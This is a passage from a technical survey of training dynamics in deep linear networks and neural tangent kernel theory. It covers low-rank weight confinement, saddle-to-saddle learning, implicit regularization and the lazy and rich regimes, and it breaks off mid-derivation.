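The block has size 2r because v must meet two conditions, each of which excludes up to r directions. The condition Φv = 0 excludes the r input directions of the target's modes. The condition on the output excludes the r input directions that the initial network maps to the modes' output directions. These two sets normally differ when the initialization doesn't depend on the data. In a network with two matrices, they correspond to the hidden vectors pₖ = W₁vₖ and qₖ = W₂ᵀuₖ, which start in unrelated directions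 and must become parallel before the mode can grow. Each mode therefore needs two hidden directions, or only one if the initialization is already decoupled, because pₖ and qₖ then lie on the same line.

The theorem also covers networks with few outputs, such as classifiers. If the last matrix has only r rows, all the earlier matrices have the same block form, and ρ stays exactly constant without weight decay. In a network with 784 white inputs, 784 units in every hidden layer and ten outputs, training would therefore change each 784-by-784 matrix only inside a 20-by-20 block, apart from the effect of weight decay.

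### Training only the block

If ε is small, the part of the network outside the blocks contributes almost nothing to the end-to-end map, because its contribution is proportional to ρ^L. Yaras and colleagues therefore discard it and train only the matrices B_l. The product of these matrices sits between the first 2r columns of U_L and of V₁, which stay fixed. This reduces the number of trainable weights from Ld² to 4Lr², or from three million to 300 for three matrices with d = 1,000 and a target of rank 5. The small network's end-to-end map followed nearly the same path as the large one's and reached the solution about ten times faster.

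Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2024) bound the error of this replacement in *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation*. The squared difference between the two maps never exceeds d − 2r times the product of the squared initial scales. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 10⁻¹⁵ in the example above. They also let each layer start at its own scale, so the confinement does not depend on balanced layers. Finding the block requires one gradient of W₁ at the start and some linear algebra, which together take about as much computation as one training step of the large network.

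The method is less exact for matrix completion, the task of recovering a matrix from some of its entries. One example is predicting how viewers would rate films they haven't seen. Deep matrix factorization does this by training a linear network's end-to-end map to match the known entries. The theorem no longer applies, because a low-rank matrix with most entries replaced by zeros usually has high rank. The important directions also turn during training, though slowly. When Yaras and colleagues kept the outer factors fixed on a rank-5 matrix of size 1,000 with 20 percent of its entries known, the small network drifted from the large one's path and recovered the missing entries poorly. Letting the outer factors move at one hundredth of the main learning rate fixed the problem, and training was still about five times faster than for the large network.

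The compressed network converged about three times faster than randomly initialized networks of similar width, probably because its outer factors already point roughly along the directions in the data. *Efficient Compression of Overparameterized Deep Models through Low-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2023) extends the approach to matrix sensing, where the data are weighted sums of a matrix's entries, and the 2024 paper adapts it to fine-tuning language models.

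### Rank grows from small weights

The block theorem limits the directions in which the weights can change, but not the order in which they change along those directions. All of a block's singular values could grow at once under the theorem, but very small initial weights make them grow in sequence, even when the weights are not orthogonal and the data are not white.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) starts from an invariant manifold. If all but k units in each hidden layer have zero incoming and outgoing weights, gradient flow leaves those weights at zero, and the network trains exactly like one of width k. The same is true after any rotation of the hidden layers, so a wide network contains many copies of every narrower network, and a path that starts in one of them stays there. In the network with three 30-by-30 matrices, a width-1 copy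 has 30 + 1 + 30 = 61 dimensions and a width-3 copy has 189. The best solution inside a width-k copy is a minimum for the narrow network, but it is a saddle for the wide one if using another hidden unit would lower the loss.

Jacot and colleagues multiply random initial weights by α and let α go to zero. They prove that, in this limit, the training path leaves the origin inside a copy of a width-1 network and approaches a saddle whose end-to-end map has rank one. This happens because the strongest mode, the one with the largest singular value in the loss gradient, outgrows all the others before they are large enough to matter. The path out of the origin is nearly a straight line, along which every layer is a fixed rank-one matrix times the same growing number.

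The proof requires the largest singular value to be unique. It guarantees this behavior with probability 1 for two or three matrices, but only with probability at least one half for more, because it does not rule out that a deeper network gets stuck near the origin. Depth lengthens the wait here too. For L > 2 matrices, the wait scales as α^{−(L−2)}, where α is the scale of the initial weights, so with four matrices, halving the initial weights makes the wait four times as long.

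Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the path leaves the rank-one saddle inside a copy of a width-2 network, approaches a saddle of rank two, and continues in this way until it reaches a solution. This is hard to prove because the path might arrive at a saddle from an exceptional direction, with no component along the best way out. The random start makes this almost impossible at the origin, but training has already shaped the path by the time it reaches the next saddle. Their experiments support the conjecture. A network of four matrices and width 100, with 22,000 weights, learned to complete a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 3. Its loss had three plateaus, and its path resembled one they built by training a width-1 network, then a width-2 network, then a width-3 network.

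Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, had reached a similar conclusion for symmetric matrices written as UUᵀ. The step-by-step procedure, which they call greedy low-rank learning, first trains U with one column until the gradient vanishes. If the loss can still fall, it adds a tiny column in the direction of fastest descent and trains all the columns together. They prove that gradient flow from vanishingly small weights follows the first phase, and that it follows each later phase if it arrives at the preceding saddle from a suitable direction. In tests on a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 with 30 percent of its entries known, gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely when the initial weights were smaller.

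Weights can also grow in stages in networks without full matrices. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) traces this behavior to diagonal linear networks, which only rescale each input coordinate and learn a few coordinates at a time.

### Depth widens the gap between large and small singular values

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derive an equation for how the singular values of the end-to-end map W change. It holds for gradient flow from balanced initial weights, on any loss that depends smoothly on W, including losses with missing entries. If σₖ is a singular value of W with output direction uₖ and input direction vₖ, then

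dσₖ/dt = L σₖ^{2−2/L} gₖ, where gₖ = −uₖᵀ∇ℓ(W)vₖ.

Here ∇ℓ(W) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the entries of W, and gₖ is the rate at which the loss falls as σₖ increases. For white inputs and a decoupled start, gₖ equals the missing strength sₖ − σₖ, which recovers the single-mode equation. In general, the singular vectors of W also turn. Arora and colleagues prove that these vectors can stop turning only when they align with the singular vectors of the gradient.

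The pull gₖ depends on W and the loss, but not directly on depth. Depth enters through the multiplier Lσₖ^{2−2/L}. The factor L speeds up all the singular values equally, while the power of σₖ makes larger ones change faster for the same pull. With one matrix, the exponent is zero, so equal pulls produce equal speeds. Adding matrices raises the exponent toward 2, which increasingly slows small singular values relative to large ones until they have grown.

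An example from Arora and colleagues shows how large the effect is. The only data point is a weighted sum of the matrix entries. Once the singular vectors have stopped turning, the pulls on any two singular values keep a constant ratio. Suppose two singular values start equal, but the pull on one is half as strong as the pull on the other. The table gives the size of the singular value with the weaker pull when the other reaches 1.

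| Number of matrices | Speed of a singular value of 1 relative to one of 0.01, under equal pull | Weaker singular value, both starting at 0.001 | Weaker singular value, both starting at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 464 | 0.0060 | 0.0000078 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.0038 | 0.0000040 |

With one matrix, the result has rank two regardless of the start. With two matrices, the weaker singular value is proportional to the square root of the starting size, so the result is nearly rank one only when the starting size is very small. With three or more, the weaker singular value is proportional to the starting size. Adding a third matrix therefore brings the result much closer to rank one, while adding a fourth helps only a little. Li and colleagues prove a similar difference for starts proportional to the identity when a rank-one matrix fits the data,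 and they expect little benefit from going much deeper than three matrices.

Experiments by Arora and colleagues are consistent with this. The researchers completed random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 with networks of two, three and four matrices. When few entries were known, the networks with three and four matrices recovered the rest much more accurately than the network with two. When many were known, all three did well. Reducing the initial weights below their standard value of 0.001 changed the results for two matrices but had no visible effect on the deeper networks. In training on 10,000 film ratings from the MovieLens collection, adding matrices again made the singular values move more slowly while small and faster once large.

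### Full-rank targets, large weights and unwhitened data

Both kinds of confinement can fail when their assumptions change. The block theorem depends on a low-rank target. With d = 30 and r = 14, the block is 28 by 28, and from r = 15 the theorem gives no restriction.

A network with small initial weights still learns in stages when the target has full rank, provided that the target's singular values differ. By the half-learning formula, 30 modes with strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on appear at nearly regular intervals when the initial weights are tiny, and the map passes through every rank from 1 to 30. After three modes, the map still lacks 16 percent of the target's squared size. The map therefore has low rank during part of training, but the final map has low rank only if a low-rank matrix fits the data.

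The block theorem holds for initial weights of any scale ε, but the growth in stages disappears when the initial weights are large. Yaras and colleagues (2024) repeat the 30-by-30 example with ε = 1. The path still has at most 109 dimensions, but the matrices do not have low rank. According to the equation for ρ in the limit of small steps, the 24 singular values outside the block fall from 1 to only about 0.4 by time 10. Jacot and colleagues tried to recover a 30-by-30 matrix of rank one from 20 percent of its entries. The error on the missing entries approached zero when the initial weights were small, but large initial weights led to matrices of almost full rank that predicted those entries no better than guessing zero for all of them.

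Weight decay can also prevent a network with very small initial weights from learning. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) shows that for networks with one output and at least three weight matrices, any weight decay turns the origin from a saddle into a local minimum. For example, in a chain of three equal weights a, with target s and decay λ, fitting the data increases a near zero at a rate of about sa², while decay reduces it at the rate λa. If a starts below roughly λ/s, decay is stronger, so a shrinks to zero and the network learns nothing. With s = 1 and λ = 0.01, this happens for any start below about 0.01.

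The block form is no longer exact when the data are unwhitened, because the gradient then contains W_L⋯W₁C_xx, and multiplying by C_xx can turn an input direction that doesn't affect the target into one that does. Yaras and colleagues trained a network with 30 inputs and three outputs on 300 unwhitened examples drawn from a normal distribution. Most singular values stayed where they started, and their singular vectors hardly turned. This is a mild test, though, because the largest eigenvalue of C_xx for such inputs is only about four times the smallest, and the ratio is far larger in many real data sets.

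Jacot and colleagues' theorem doesn't require whitened inputs. The loss gradient at zero is proportional to C_yx with or without whitening, so a network with tiny weights still leaves the origin along the strongest mode of C_yx. It then approaches a saddle that is generally the best rank-one fit to the data. That fit can point in a different direction from the strongest mode, in which case the path has to bend.

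### Low rank or small nuclear norm

When some entries of a matrix are missing, many matrices fit the known ones, and the training method determines which of them the network finds. Arora and colleagues examine a 2017 conjecture by Gunasekar and colleagues that a two-matrix network trained with small steps from small initial weights finds the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). Minimizing this sum often produces a low-rank matrix, and it is a convex problem that standard methods can solve, so the conjecture would have explained the network's behavior by a familiar rule.

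Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for measurements whose matrices commute, which amounts to observing only diagonal entries in some fixed basis. Arora and colleagues extended the proof to networks of any depth. This extension cast doubt on the conjecture, because adding matrices improved the recovery of missing entries, which should not happen if gradient descent minimizes the nuclear norm at every depth. With many known entries, their networks did find the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, but that matrix also had the lowest rank, so the result doesn't show which quantity gradient descent minimizes. With few known entries, the networks found matrices with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a smoothed count of the non-negligible singular values.

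Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, give a two-by-two example in which keeping the nuclear norm small conflicts with getting close to low rank. The matrix's off-diagonal entries are both 1, its bottom-right entry is 0, and its top-left entry x is unknown. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, where both singular values are 1. The product of the singular values is 1 for every x, so as x grows, one grows and the other shrinks toward zero, bringing the matrix closer to rank one. Razin and Cohen prove that, with probability at least one half over the random start, x grows toward infinity as the loss approaches zero, and every norm of the matrix grows with it.

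The sign of the determinant explains this. In Arora and colleagues' equation, a singular value slows down as it approaches zero and never crosses it, so the determinant of the end-to-end map keeps its initial sign. Every exact solution has determinant −1, so if the determinant starts positive, the network can approach zero loss only by making x so large that x times the shrinking bottom-right entry stays above the product of the other two entries.

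The 2017 conjecture formally applies only when training converges to a finite solution, which does not happen in this example. Li and colleagues gave a counterexample in which it does, using a symmetric 4-by-4 matrix with six known entries, some equal to 1 and some to 100. One matrix that fits these entries has rank two and the smallest possible nuclear norm, 400. Another has rank one and nuclear norm 20,002. Gradient flow from vanishingly small weights converges to the second, which refutes the conjecture as Gunasekar and colleagues stated it.

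Yaras and colleagues also contrast their theorem with the nuclear-norm view, but the theorem has little bearing on this dispute. It assumes that every entry of the target is known, so only one end-to-end map fits the data, and that map has both the lowest rank and the smallest norm. Greedy growth also applies when entries are missing, but it does not guarantee the lowest rank either, because it adds a column whenever training stalls above the minimum loss, even if a better solution exists with the current number of columns.

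## The neural tangent kernel: training as regression with a fixed kernel

A deep linear network learns in stages because the gradient of each weight matrix depends on the other matrices, which grow during training. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) studied a limit in which the gradients of a nonlinear network's outputs stop changing. They proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the outputs change exactly as they would in regression with a fixed kernel, a function that assigns a similarity to every pair of inputs. With a fixed kernel and squared error, the training equations are linear and can be solved exactly for any data set.

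### From moving weights to moving outputs

Under gradient flow the weights move at the rate dθ/dt = −Jᵀr, where J is the Jacobian and r lists the errors on the training outputs. By the chain rule, the outputs f on the training set move at the rate J dθ/dt. Combining the two gives

df/dt = −JJᵀr = −Kr.

The matrix K = JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) on the training set. The same definition works for any two inputs, in the training set or not. For a network with one output,

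K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ).

The output on a new input x changes at the rate −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)rᵢ. Each training example contributes to this rate in proportion to its error rᵢ and its kernel value K(x, xᵢ). If the gradients at x and xᵢ are perpendicular, training on xᵢ has no immediate effect on the output at x.

Jacot and colleagues call this motion kernel gradient descent. It simplifies the problem because the usual losses are convex in the outputs, though not in the weights. The loss falls at the rate rᵀKr. If K is positive definite, meaning rᵀKr > 0 for every nonzero r, the loss keeps falling as long as any error remains.

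The equation df/dt = −Kr holds for any differentiable network of any width. It is hard to solve because K depends on the weights, which change during training. For example, in the network with two weights and output ab, K is a² + b². The earlier equation du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) is therefore the kernel equation for a single training example. From a balanced start at u₀ = 0.001 with s = 1, K grows from 0.002 to 2. This growth makes the learning curve a sigmoid, whereas with a constant K the curve would approach s exponentially.

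### Small changes that add up

In Jacot and colleagues' networks, a layer that receives n activations α from the layer below computes

(1/√n)Wα + βb

and then applies the nonlinearity σ, except at the output. The vector b holds the biases, which are trainable constants, and β sets their influence. Every entry of W and b starts as an independent draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The usual practice is to omit the factor 1/√n and start with smaller weights. Both conventions give the same initial function, but the explicit factor also multiplies every weight's gradient by 1/√n.

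Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, work through a small case that shows what this does. The input x is a single number, the network has m hidden units, and

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢσ(wᵢx).

Each vᵢ stays fixed at +1 or −1, and only the wᵢ train. The derivative of the output with respect to wᵢ is vᵢσ′(wᵢx)x/√m, so the kernel is

K(x, x′) = (xx′/m) Σᵢ σ′(wᵢx)σ′(wᵢx′).

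This is an average over m random hidden units. By the law of large numbers, it is nearly the same for every random draw of the weights when m is large.

During training, each weight in a network with m hidden units moves by an amount of order 1/√m. With 10,000 hidden units, weights of typical size 1 move by about 0.01. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is also about 0.01, so each weight's movement changes the output by about 0.0001. Gradient descent moves all the weights in directions that reduce the error, so these small changes add up to a change of about 1 in the output. The kernel hardly changes, because it is an average of products of the slopes σ′(wᵢx), and each slope shifts by only about 0.01.

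The kernel stays constant because, as the network widens, the output becomes almost a linear function of the weights over any fixed distance. Liu and colleagues argue that the small movement of individual weights does not fully explain the constant kernel. The whole weight vector still travels a distance of about √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, and this distance stays of order one however wide the network is, because the output must change by a fixed amount and its gradient has a bounded length. In the small network, the matrix of the output's second derivatives is diagonal with entries of order 1/√m, while the length of the gradient does not shrink with width. Liu and colleagues prove that the second derivatives shrink at nearly this rate in deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks too.

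They also give a case in which the weights move just as little but the kernel changes. If a wide network's output f passes through a final nonlinearity φ, the kernel gains a factor φ′(f)². For the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, this factor falls by 87 percent as the final output rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Widening the hidden layers does not reduce this change.

### The kernel at infinite width

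Jacot and colleagues' Theorem 1 describes the kernel before training. If σ is Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded, the random kernel of a network with L weight matrices converges in probability to a fixed function Θ⁽ᴸ⁾(x, x′) as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity. If the network has several outputs, they all have this same kernel and do not affect one another.

Two recursions give this function, one layer at a time. With n₀ input coordinates,

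Σ⁽¹⁾(x, x′) = x·x′/n₀ + β²

Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) = E[σ(g(x))σ(g(x′))] + β²

Θ⁽¹⁾(x, x′) = Σ⁽¹⁾(x, x′)

Θ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) = Θ⁽ˡ⁾(x, x′) E[σ′(g(x))σ′(g(x′))] + Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′).

Here E is an average over pairs g(x) and g(x′) that follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ⁽ˡ⁾. These pairs represent the values a random wide layer computes for x and x′ before applying σ. In the last line, Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ comes from training the top layer, and the product from training all the layers below it.

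For example, take a network with two weight matrices, no biases and the nonlinearity ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If every input has squared length n₀, the kernel depends only on the angle between the two inputs. It is 1 for identical inputs, 0.47 at 60 degrees, 0.16 at 90 degrees and 0 for opposite inputs. A small training step that raises the output on one input therefore raises the output on an input 60 degrees away by 47 percent as much.

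By Theorem 2, the kernel stays at this limit during training: as the widths grow, it converges to Θ⁽ᴸ⁾ uniformly over the whole training interval from 0 to T. The theorem requires σ to have bounded first and second derivatives, and the size of the error, added up over that interval, to remain bounded as the widths grow. Least-squares training satisfies the condition on the error because the error never grows during training.

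The proofs of both theorems send the widths to infinity one layer at a time, starting with the first hidden layer. ReLU falls outside Theorem 2 because its slope jumps at zero. Jacot and colleagues think the smoothness assumptions are probably unnecessary, and they use ReLU in all their experiments.

The activation of each hidden unit changes by an amount of order 1/√n, which vanishes in the limit. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this as a complaint about the theory, because it means the network does not learn features. Training the lower layers still affects the function because their many small changes add up. The product term in the recursion measures the lower layers' contribution.

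### Each component of the error decays exponentially

For least squares, let the loss be half the squared error averaged over the N training examples. With a fixed kernel, the error r = f − y follows

dr/dt = −(1/N)Θr,

where Θ now stands for the matrix of kernel values on the training set. Let u₁, u₂, … be the eigenvectors of Θ/N and λ₁, λ₂, … its eigenvalues. The equation then separates into one equation per eigenvector, with the solution

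uₖ·r(t) = e^{−λₖt} uₖ·r(0).

Each eigenvector is a pattern of outputs across the training set. Training reduces the error along each pattern at a fixed rate specific to that pattern, independently of the others. Jacot and colleagues call these patterns kernel principal components.

They calculated the three largest eigenvalues for 512 MNIST digits, using a network of width 10,000 to approximate the limiting kernel. The table applies the exponential formula to those eigenvalues. At their learning rate of 1, one unit of time is one step.

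| Component | Eigenvalue | Time to halve the error | Error left at t = 100 | Error left at t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0457 | 15 | 1% | 0% |
| Second | 0.00108 | 642 | 90% | 34% |
| Third | 0.00078 | 889 | 92% | 46% |

After 100 steps, the network has almost eliminated the first component of the error and has hardly begun on the other two. This is weaker evidence for low-dimensional learning than it may seem, because the first component is almost the constant function. Learning it mostly means getting the average output right, which doesn't help tell one digit from another. The gap between the first two eigenvalues also depends on the treatment of the biases. Jacot and colleagues used β = 0.1 and report that β = 1 makes the gap about ten times larger. The second and third components vary from digit to digit, but their eigenvalues differ by a factor of only 1.4.

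If Θ is positive definite, the training error eventually vanishes. Jacot and colleagues prove that it is positive definite for distinct inputs of length 1, provided that the network has at least two weight matrices and σ is not a polynomial. The final output on a new input x is then

f(x) = k(x)ᵀΘ⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀΘ⁻¹f₀],

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs, f₀(x) is the initial output on x, and f₀ without an argument lists the initial training outputs. The first term is ordinary kernel regression. The bracket is left over from the random initial function and is zero on the training set. Jacot and colleagues also suggest stopping training early, because the components with small eigenvalues are typically the noisier ones.

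### What a fixed kernel implies about the path

Jacot and colleagues describe the motion of the outputs. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, worked out the corresponding path of the weights. They replace the network by its linearization, the best linear approximation around the initial weights θ₀:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀).

The linearized network is still a nonlinear function of x, but its Jacobian J₀ never changes. Training it is the same as linear regression with the gradients ∇f₀(x) in place of the inputs. With K₀ = J₀J₀ᵀ and the squared error summed over examples, the weights follow

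θ(t) − θ₀ = −J₀ᵀK₀⁻¹(I − e^{−K₀t})r(0).

The factor J₀ᵀ on the left means the displacement is always a combination of the rows of J₀. The bound of NC directions therefore applies to the whole path, whereas for a general network it applies only to a single step. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a network with one output and five hidden layers of 2,048 units learned to sort 256 small color images into two classes. The network has about 23 million weights, but the path of its linearization lies in a flat region of at most 256 dimensions.

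The change in each weight matrix also has limited rank. In a fully connected network, the gradient of an output with respect to one weight matrix has rank one. For a single example, the gradients of all outputs share the same input-side vector, the activations entering the layer. These vectors stay fixed in the linearized network, so after training on N examples, the total change to each matrix has rank at most N. Here the change has rank at most 256, in matrices of size 2,048.

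How many of these dimensions the path uses depends on the eigenvalues and the training time. In terms of the singular value decomposition of J₀, the displacement along vₖ is, up to sign,

(1 − e^{−λₖt})(uₖ·r(0))/σₖ, with λₖ = σₖ².

By time t, the network has learned a substantial part of a component only if λₖt is of order one or more. If just a few eigenvalues exceed 1/t, the outputs have moved in just a few directions.

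The weights can spread over several dimensions even when the predictions follow a nearly one-dimensional path. The formula for the weights divides by σₖ, so weak components need a larger change in the weights for the same change in the outputs. Suppose the initial error were the same size in all three of the MNIST components. At t = 100, training would have removed 99, 10 and 8 percent of it. The displacements in weight space would be in the ratio 4.6 to 3.1 to 2.7, so the first direction would account for only 56 percent of the squared distance traveled. If training continued to convergence, the weights would move more than six times as far along the second direction as along the first.

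The number of learned components grows throughout training. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the theory of kernels, including the NTK, whose k-th eigenvalue shrinks like k^{−b} for some b above 1. For these kernels, the number of components with λₖt above 1 grows like t^{1/b}. With b = 2, training 100 times longer multiplies that number by ten. If b is close to 1, the number grows almost in proportion to training time, so the path is low-dimensional only early in training.

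The targets also matter, because a direction with a large eigenvalue contributes nothing if the initial error has no component along it. Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, measured how well the labels align with the dominant directions in ResNet20, a small image network. They trained it on 9,999 images from three classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. With three outputs per image, the label vector has about 30,000 dimensions. At initialization, the 50 directions with the largest singular values of the Jacobian contained 52 percent of the label vector's squared length. A fixed kernel would therefore fit about half of that squared length quickly, in these few directions, and the rest slowly. After training, the top 50 directions of the new Jacobian contained 97 percent, so the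 network's kernel had adapted to the labels.

A kernel can also have too few useful components for the network to learn. *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) analyzes the layer-by-layer recursion for the kernel at great depth. For most choices of the initial weight and bias variances, the kernel converges exponentially with depth to the same value for every pair of distinct inputs. A constant kernel has a single nonzero eigenvalue, which belongs to the constant function. Training then follows a one-dimensional path, but the network cannot learn to distinguish its inputs. A special choice of variances, the edge of chaos, slows this convergence but does not prevent it. With 300 layers on MNIST, the linearized network reached about 10 percent accuracy, no better than guessing, while stochastic gradient descent successfully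 trained the network itself when it was initialized at the edge of chaos.

### How this differs from learning in deep linear networks

Lee and colleagues point out that deep linear networks are linear in their inputs but not in their weights, whereas very wide networks behave linearly in their weights but usually not in their inputs. A very wide deep linear network is linear in both, so it allows a direct comparison of the two theories. If σ is the identity and there are no biases, every average of slopes in the recursion is 1, and the kernel is

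Θ⁽ᴸ⁾(x, x′) = L x·x′/n₀.

This is the kernel of a network with a single weight matrix, multiplied by L. In the infinite-width limit, a deep linear network therefore trains like a single matrix with a learning rate L times as large. With whitened inputs, it learns all the modes at the same rate instead of one by one, as in Saxe and colleagues' solution. The two settings differ only in the width and the scale of the initial weights. If the inputs are not whitened, the network first learns the directions in which they vary most, even if the targets depend on other directions.

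In a deep linear network with decoupled initial weights, the path lies in a flat region with two dimensions per mode of the input-output correlation, so changing the targets changes the region. With a fixed kernel, however, the architecture, the inputs and the random initial weights determine the subspace containing the path before training begins, and the targets affect only how far the path goes in each direction.

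The learning curves also have different shapes. With a fixed kernel, the loss is a sum of decaying exponentials, so it falls fastest at the start and then more and more slowly. It can never level off and then drop again. In 2021, Jacot and colleagues saw this difference in simulations of deep linear networks learning a noisy low-rank matrix. With initial weights at the NTK scale, the size of the gradient fell steadily to zero. With much smaller initial weights, it fell near each saddle and rose again as the network escaped.

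In both theories strong components are learned before weak ones, but a fixed kernel separates them much less sharply. If one component has twice the eigenvalue of another, a network with a fixed kernel has learned 68 percent of the slower component by the time it has learned 90 percent of the faster one, regardless of the initial weights. In a balanced two-matrix linear network with modes of strength 1 and 0.5, when the stronger mode is 90 percent learned, the weaker one is 16 percent learned if both start at 0.001, and 0.6 percent learned if both start at one millionth. A fixed kernel can produce a comparable separation only if its eigenvalues differ by a large factor.

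### Networks of finite width

The theorems describe a limit, so Jacot and colleagues tested how closely finite networks approach it. In their first experiment, they trained networks with four weight matrices to reproduce the product of two input coordinates. They compared the kernel at widths 500 and 10,000, with ten random initializations each, before training and after 200 steps. At width 500, the kernel varied noticeably between initializations and grew during training, an effect they call inflation. At width 10,000, it varied less and stayed almost fixed during training. The average kernel before training was nearly the same at both widths.

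In a second experiment, they tested the exponential solution by setting the target to the network's initial function plus half of the second MNIST component, so that the error lay entirely along one eigenvector. In the infinite-width limit, the outputs should then move in a straight line toward the target, and the error should shrink as e^{−0.00108t}. They trained two networks at each of the widths 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The outputs of wider networks stayed closer to the line, and their progress along it matched the predicted curve more closely. The narrower networks converged faster than the theory predicts, possibly because their kernels grew, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate.

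These straight lines are paths of predictions. Lee and colleagues extended the comparison to the weights and proved a stronger limit theorem, in which all hidden layers have the same width n and grow together. If the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel is above zero and the learning rate is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), the outputs of the network and its linearization differ by at most order 1/√n. With probability close to 1, this bound holds throughout training, for gradient descent with finite steps as well as gradient flow.

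In networks with three hidden layers of width n, trained on 128 MNIST digits for about 131,000 steps, the change in the first and last weight matrices relative to their initial size shrank like 1/√n. For the middle matrices, it shrank like 1/n. Both rates are consistent with the weights moving a total distance that does not depend on width, because a middle matrix has n² entries and an initial size of order n, while the outer matrices have initial sizes of order √n. The change in the kernel shrank at a rate closer to 1/n than to the theorem's bound of 1/√n.

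For the network with 23 million weights, the formulas closely matched the outputs, the loss and a random sample of weights throughout training. The formulas matched better with the network's own initial kernel than with the infinite-width kernel. Lee and colleagues also trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using momentum and small batches. Its outputs and accuracy stayed close to those of its linearization.

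In their experiments, the gap between a network and its linearization shrank with width but grew with the number of training examples, so keeping the gap small on a larger data set requires a wider network. With cross-entropy loss, the gap could become much larger late in training, because some outputs keep growing instead of settling at a target value.

The widths that guarantee this behavior are far larger than the widths at which it appears in experiments. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proved a convergence theorem for networks with one hidden layer and checked every step with the proof assistant Lean. The theorem covers smooth, bounded nonlinearities such as tanh and assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the average initial kernel is at least λ₀ > 0. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability the squared error is at most e^{−λ₀t/2}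 times its initial value at every time t. For this to hold with 99 percent probability on 16 training examples, the theorem requires between 2.5 and 5.4 quadrillion hidden units, depending on the inputs. Lee and colleagues saw close agreement with 256 examples and only 2,048 units per layer.

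## How the initial weights decide whether the kernel stays fixed

A two-matrix linear network can learn its modes in sequence while its kernel grows, or learn them all at the same rate while its kernel hardly changes. The network with two weights and output abx is enough to show how the initial weights decide between these outcomes. Suppose it trains on one example with input 1 and target s. Its kernel is K = a² + b², and gradient flow keeps δ = a² − b² constant, as the exact solutions showed. With u = ab, this gives K² = δ² + 4u², so

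K = √(δ² + 4u²) and du/dt = √(δ² + 4u²)(s − u).

The kernel can change only through u, which moves from its starting value to s. If |δ| is much larger than 2s, this change in u barely affects the square root, so K stays near |δ| and the error shrinks as e^{−|δ|t}. If δ is zero and u is positive, K is 2u and the equation is logistic. The table gives four cases for s = 1. The last column is the angle by which the Jacobian row (b, a) turns during training. The gradient can only point along this row.

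| δ | Starting output | Kernel at start | Kernel at end | Time when half learned | Turn of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 3.45 | 0° |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.82 | 44° |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.60 | 32° |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10.2 | 0.07 | 6° |

In the first case, the output takes 2.4 units of time to reach 10 percent of the target and only 2.2 more to reach 90 percent, so learning plateaus and then jumps. In the last, the error halves every 0.07 units from the start. The first network trains in the rich regime, where the kernel changes substantially, and the last in the lazy regime, where it stays almost constant. The transition between the two regimes is gradual. The lazy network learns faster partly because its weights are larger, which also reduces its largest stable learning rate from 1 to about 0.2.

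The path through weight space is nearly straight at both ends of the range and bends most in between. A straight path is not evidence that a network is lazy. In the balanced network, a and b stay equal, so the row keeps its direction even though the kernel grows a thousandfold.

### The kernel of a two-layer linear network

For a network with output W₂W₁x, the kernel between output i on input x and output j on input x′ is

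K_ij(x, x′) = 1_ij xᵀW₁ᵀW₁x′ + (W₂W₂ᵀ)_ij x·x′,

where 1_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The first term comes from training W₂ and the second from training W₁. The product xᵀW₁ᵀW₁x′ also measures how similar two inputs are in the hidden layer, so this part of the kernel changes whenever the network's internal representation of its inputs does.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solve this network for initial weights that satisfy

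W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI.

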